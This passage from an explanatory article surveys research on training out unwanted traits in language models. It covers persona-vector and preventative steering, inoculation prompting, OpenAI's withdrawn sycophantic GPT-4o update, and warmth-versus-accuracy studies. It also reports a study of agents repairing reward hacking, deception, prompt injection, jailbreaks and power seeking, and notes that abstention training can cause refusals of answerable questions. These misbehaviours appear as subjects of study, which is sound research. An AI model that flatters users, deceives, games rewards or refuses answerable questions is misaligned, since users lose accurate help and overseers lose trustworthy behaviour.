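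| Model and test | Original | Flourishing | Loving | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 45.9 | 42.9 | 45.4 | 34.1 |
| Llama, MMLU | 67.4 | 64.1 | 65.3 | 53.9 |
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 54.7 | 47.9 | 47.4 | 35.6 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 74.1 | 74.2 | 74.4 | 73.5 |
| Gemma, TruthfulQA | 43.9 | 44.5 | 46.6 | 35.8 |
| Gemma, MMLU | 60.6 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 56.8 |

Both benign characters lowered Qwen's TruthfulQA score by about seven points, too much to attribute to chance, although Maiya and colleagues conclude that only the harmful character reduced ability. The flourishing character is supposed to tell hard truths, yet it raised only one model's score, by 0.6 points.

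The harmful character's constitution calls for plausible but misleading answers. With this character, Qwen lost 19 points on TruthfulQA but less than one on MMLU, so it evidently kept its knowledge and became more inclined to choose falsehoods. Llama also lost 13.5 points on MMLU. It may have been choosing wrong answers there too, or training on misleading answers may have damaged its knowledge.

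### Steering during training

Developers sometimes need to train a model on data that would also teach it a bad trait. They can subtract the trait's persona vector afterwards, but the model loses some ability. Anthropic had better results from adding the vector during training, a method called *preventative steering*. This kept the traits from forming and lowered MMLU scores little or not at all.

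It seems odd to prevent flattery by steering a model towards it. Suppose we measure flattery as a position along a direction. The model starts at 1, and the training answers come from a flatterer at 5. Ordinary training changes the model's weights until it reaches 5. If the researchers add 4 along that direction during training, the model is already at 5, so nothing pushes its weights to change. When they remove the added 4 at the end, the model is back at 1. In this simple picture:

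learned change = level in the data − starting level − amount added

Adding only 2 would leave the model at 3, and adding 6 would leave it at −1. Real training is less exact, because a model can also learn the trait in ways that don't lie along the vector.

Subtracting 4 after ordinary training also brings the flattering answers back from 5 to 1. But it shifts every other activation too, so an answer that had stayed at 1 ends up at −3. This is probably one reason steering after training reduces the model's ability. After preventative steering, the model runs without a vector.

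A model's MMLU score can stay stable while other things about the model change. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, trained three models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers, which raised the trait scores to between 89 and 100 percent. With the strongest preventative steering they tried, sycophancy scores were still between 28 and 76 percent, and hallucination scores between 70 and 95 percent. They steered only one layer, which may explain why so much of each trait remained.

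Steering against hallucination had a much larger effect on refusals. After training on hallucinated answers, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 61 percent of the attacks in the HarmBench test. Preventative steering reduced this to 22 percent. The rate fell from 72 to 4 percent in one Qwen model and from 91 to 6 percent in another. Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects, and on another test it raised the larger Qwen model's compliance with unsafe requests from 42 to 59 percent. MMLU scores moved by at most about two points as Tang and colleagues varied the steering strength. Each result comes from a single run.

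Inoculation prompting works like preventative steering but uses a prompt instead of a vector. In one test, researchers trained a model on answers that were both playful and brief, with prompts that asked for brevity. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that the model became almost as playful as with ordinary training but hardly any briefer than before.

An unwanted trait may still be easy to elicit after training. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes models trained on insecure code with a system prompt that called them malicious and evil. Without such a prompt they behaved normally, but the prompt "You are evil" easily brought the misconduct back. Training had changed the models' default behaviour without removing their ability to behave badly.

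### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows that an ordinary training choice can create a trait by accident, in this case sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which helped to weaken the main reward. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and each change had looked useful on its own.

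A shift in weighting can reverse which answer training favours:

| Answer | Main reward | User rating | Total at 80:20 | Total at 50:50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

In this made-up example, the honest answer scores higher when the main reward makes up 80 percent of the total, but the flattering answer scores higher when the two rewards count equally. The model's behaviour can therefore change without the model gaining new knowledge.

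OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. On Sunday night it changed the system prompt, which it says was meant to reduce much of the harm quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback undid the training rather than repairing the updated model. Still, returning to a model with less recent data made the chatbot less sycophantic, so missing knowledge can't have been the cause. OpenAI published no sycophancy scores from before and after, so the size of the change is unknown.

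### Warmth and accuracy

OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the update, that trying to be supportive can have unintended side effects. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested whether warmth has such effects in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026, first released in 2025). They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies to sound warmer without changing their content, then trained five models on the rewritten replies.

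The warm models made more mistakes on questions about general knowledge, popular falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The increase averaged 7.4 percentage points, but it was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In one example, a user who felt down said they thought the Earth was flat, and the warm model agreed.

Missing knowledge is an unlikely cause of the errors. All five models did about as well as before on a mathematics test, and four did on MMLU, where Llama-8B lost 8.6 points. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower.

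Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth causes the decline. They trained three models with about 8 billion parameters on nearly 16,000 conversations from the same public collection, using either the original replies or warm rewrites. Training on the original replies did about as much damage overall as training on the warm ones. Llama's TruthfulQA score fell from 74 to 65 percent in both cases. They attribute the damage to the mismatch between long chats and short test questions.

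The two studies used different controls. Ibrahim and colleagues used GPT-4o to write both the warm and the cold replies, whereas Shi and colleagues took their neutral replies from whichever version of ChatGPT people had been using. Learning to imitate an older chatbot may itself damage a model. Shi and colleagues also used almost ten times as many conversations, and their models were smaller than the three in the cold test.

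A second experiment by Shi and colleagues gives some support to the original claim. They wrote new training data that resembled the tests, with GPT-4o producing both versions of the answers. One version was always warm. The other had a tone suited to the task, such as firm for sycophantic prompts and professional for medical ones. Warm training hardly changed TruthfulQA scores, but it lowered honesty on MASK, the test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure:

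| Model | Original | Always warm | Tone suited to task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 68% | 55% | 62% |

The second version also trained the models to stand firm, so tone may not explain the whole difference. With only 125 test questions, the gap for DeepSeek could be due to chance. Even so, these results suggest that warmth affects whether a model sticks to what it believes more than whether it can recall facts.

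The effect of a friendly character also varies between models. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) compared agreeable and disagreeable characters in 13 open models and found that agreeableness increased sycophancy much more in Llama 3.1 8B than in GPT-OSS 20B. Better training data may separate warmth from compliance. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports that training for warmth also made models more likely to answer harmful requests. Cheung and Yang therefore rewrote the users' messages to be disagreeable and paired them with warm, calming replies, so that the training data included examples of warmth without agreement.

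### Ten failures in small models

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is the widest test of repair by training, covering ten failures. AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods for open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, working on one failure at a time. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, looked at the scores and tried again. They could not copy answers from a stronger model.

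For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method had closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

The score for each failure is the geometric mean of the results from its three to five benchmarks, which is lower when they are uneven. Closing 90, 90 and 10 percent of three gaps gives 43 percent, compared with 63 percent for an ordinary average.

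| Failure | What the model did | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | exploited a flawed measure of success | 96% |
| Deception | contradicted its own beliefs under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | obeyed instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | answered disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | let demographic group affect what it wrote | 60% |
| Privacy violation | revealed personal information | 57% |
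| Power seeking | took harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | went beyond what a supplied source supported | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | answered confidently when it didn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | gave way to the user's belief | 26% |

The best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw and on larger models. The figures are somewhat too high because each is the best of many noisy attempts, usually 150 or more. Readers also can't use them to rank the failures by how trait-like they are, since the models and benchmarks differed between failures.

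Many of the repairs relied on abilities the models already had. About three quarters of the methods used the model's own outputs as training data. For deception, the best method trained Gemma-2-2B to give the same answer under pressure that it gave without pressure. For sycophancy, Anthropic reports that the agents steered the model away from giving in, then trained it on the better answers that resulted.

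The choice of tests favoured this kind of repair. Chen and colleagues excluded any benchmark on which a model scored below 5 percent, because such a low score may mean that the model lacks the ability. The study therefore shows that training can fix many failures in models that have some of the necessary skill, but it does not show whether training helps models that have none.

The main side effect was worse instruction following. All ten methods lowered scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys exact requirements such as those for format, and five lowered them by 9.5 to 12 points. The method for reward hacking also lowered the mathematics score by 10 points. MMLU scores stayed level or rose for eight of the ten. The researchers meant to reject methods that damaged ability, but their check used so few questions that it could miss a drop of 11 points or more.

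They also did not check whether the model trained against sycophancy still accepted corrections when the user was right. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that suppressing sycophancy can weaken this ability, much as prompts against sycophancy can make a model cold.

The approach may work on stronger models too. Claude Sonnet 5 developed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65 percent of the gap on a combined test of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released model.

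### Training a model to say it doesn't know

Fabrication is harder to repair than deception because the model may not know the right answer, but training can teach it to abstain. One way is to ask the model each question several times, keep the answers it reliably gets right, replace the rest with "I don't know" and train on the result. How many correct answers the model loses depends on how well it can distinguish questions it can answer from those it can't.

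Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and we sort its answers by confidence:

| Confidence | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| High | 475 | 25 |
| Medium | 100 | 150 |
| Low | 25 | 225 |

Teaching the model to decline when its confidence is low removes 225 wrong answers and 25 right ones. Teaching it to decline at medium confidence as well removes another 150 wrong answers and 100 right ones. No cutoff raises the number of right answers above 600.

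The nearest case in Chen and colleagues' study is concealing uncertainty. The agents trained Olmo-3-7B to signal what it didn't know, and closed 39 percent of the gap on tests that included knowing when to decline. The researchers did not report how many answerable questions the model began to refuse, and their MMLU check could not detect such refusals because it compared the probabilities of the four answer letters and gave the model no way to decline. Encouraging a model to abstain can cause such refusals, as when Hintsanen's instruction to do so made GPT-4o decline a question it could have answered.

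A search tool can raise the number of right answers. If the model in the example declined to answer at medium and low confidence, it would leave 500 questions unanswered. If a search found the answers to 400 of those questions and the model used the results correctly, its total would rise from 475 right answers to 875.

Chen and colleagues studied a form of hallucination in which a model is supplied with the facts but still adds others. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B scored only 57.7 percent on a test of whether its answers stayed within a supplied text. Some of these errors may come from poor reading, since the model is small. But training closed 40 percent of the gap across the hallucination tests without supplying new facts, so disposition probably played a part. A chatbot with a search tool may therefore still need this kind of training.

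### Training new facts into a model

Developers can also try to fill a gap in a model's knowledge by training it on the missing facts, but this can make it hallucinate more. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) describes an experiment that varied how many training examples contained facts new to the model. The model learned these examples much more slowly than ones that matched what it already knew, and its tendency to hallucinate rose in proportion to how many of them it learned.

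One explanation is that the training changes a disposition. The model can't easily tell a true fact it has never encountered from an invented one, so training it to state such facts may teach it to state things it has no basis for. Another explanation is that learning new facts damages the model's knowledge of old ones, which would be a loss of capability.

Later work supports the second explanation. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that training on new people quickly made a model worse at recalling people it had learned about earlier. Mixing the old facts back into the training helped only partly. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) identifies interference between new and stored facts as a main cause, and reports more forgetting where the two overlap more. Training the model to keep its outputs close to those of its earlier version reduced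 the errors and still let it learn the new facts. Freezing some of its weights also reduced the errors, but then the model didn't learn the new facts.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) proposes the simpler remedy of adding a few familiar facts late in training. The remedy's success fits both explanations, since familiar facts could improve the model's recall or restore its tendency to state only facts it has learned.

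A model that has learned new facts this way may still be unable to use them well. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026) found that Llama-2 did not reason reliably about material it had learned from new question-and-answer pairs.

Other evidence suggests a change in disposition. Researchers who had worked on persona vectors trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts about events after its original training. Its accuracy on those facts rose from about 6 to 93 percent, but it also hallucinated more. Subtracting the hallucination vector after training brought hallucination back to its original level but cut accuracy on the new facts to 37 percent. Adding the vector during training, this time at every layer, also kept hallucination at its original level, and accuracy was 79 percent. The model could therefore learn most of the new facts without becoming more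 prone to hallucinate, although it missed about one in seven of those it had learned without the vector.
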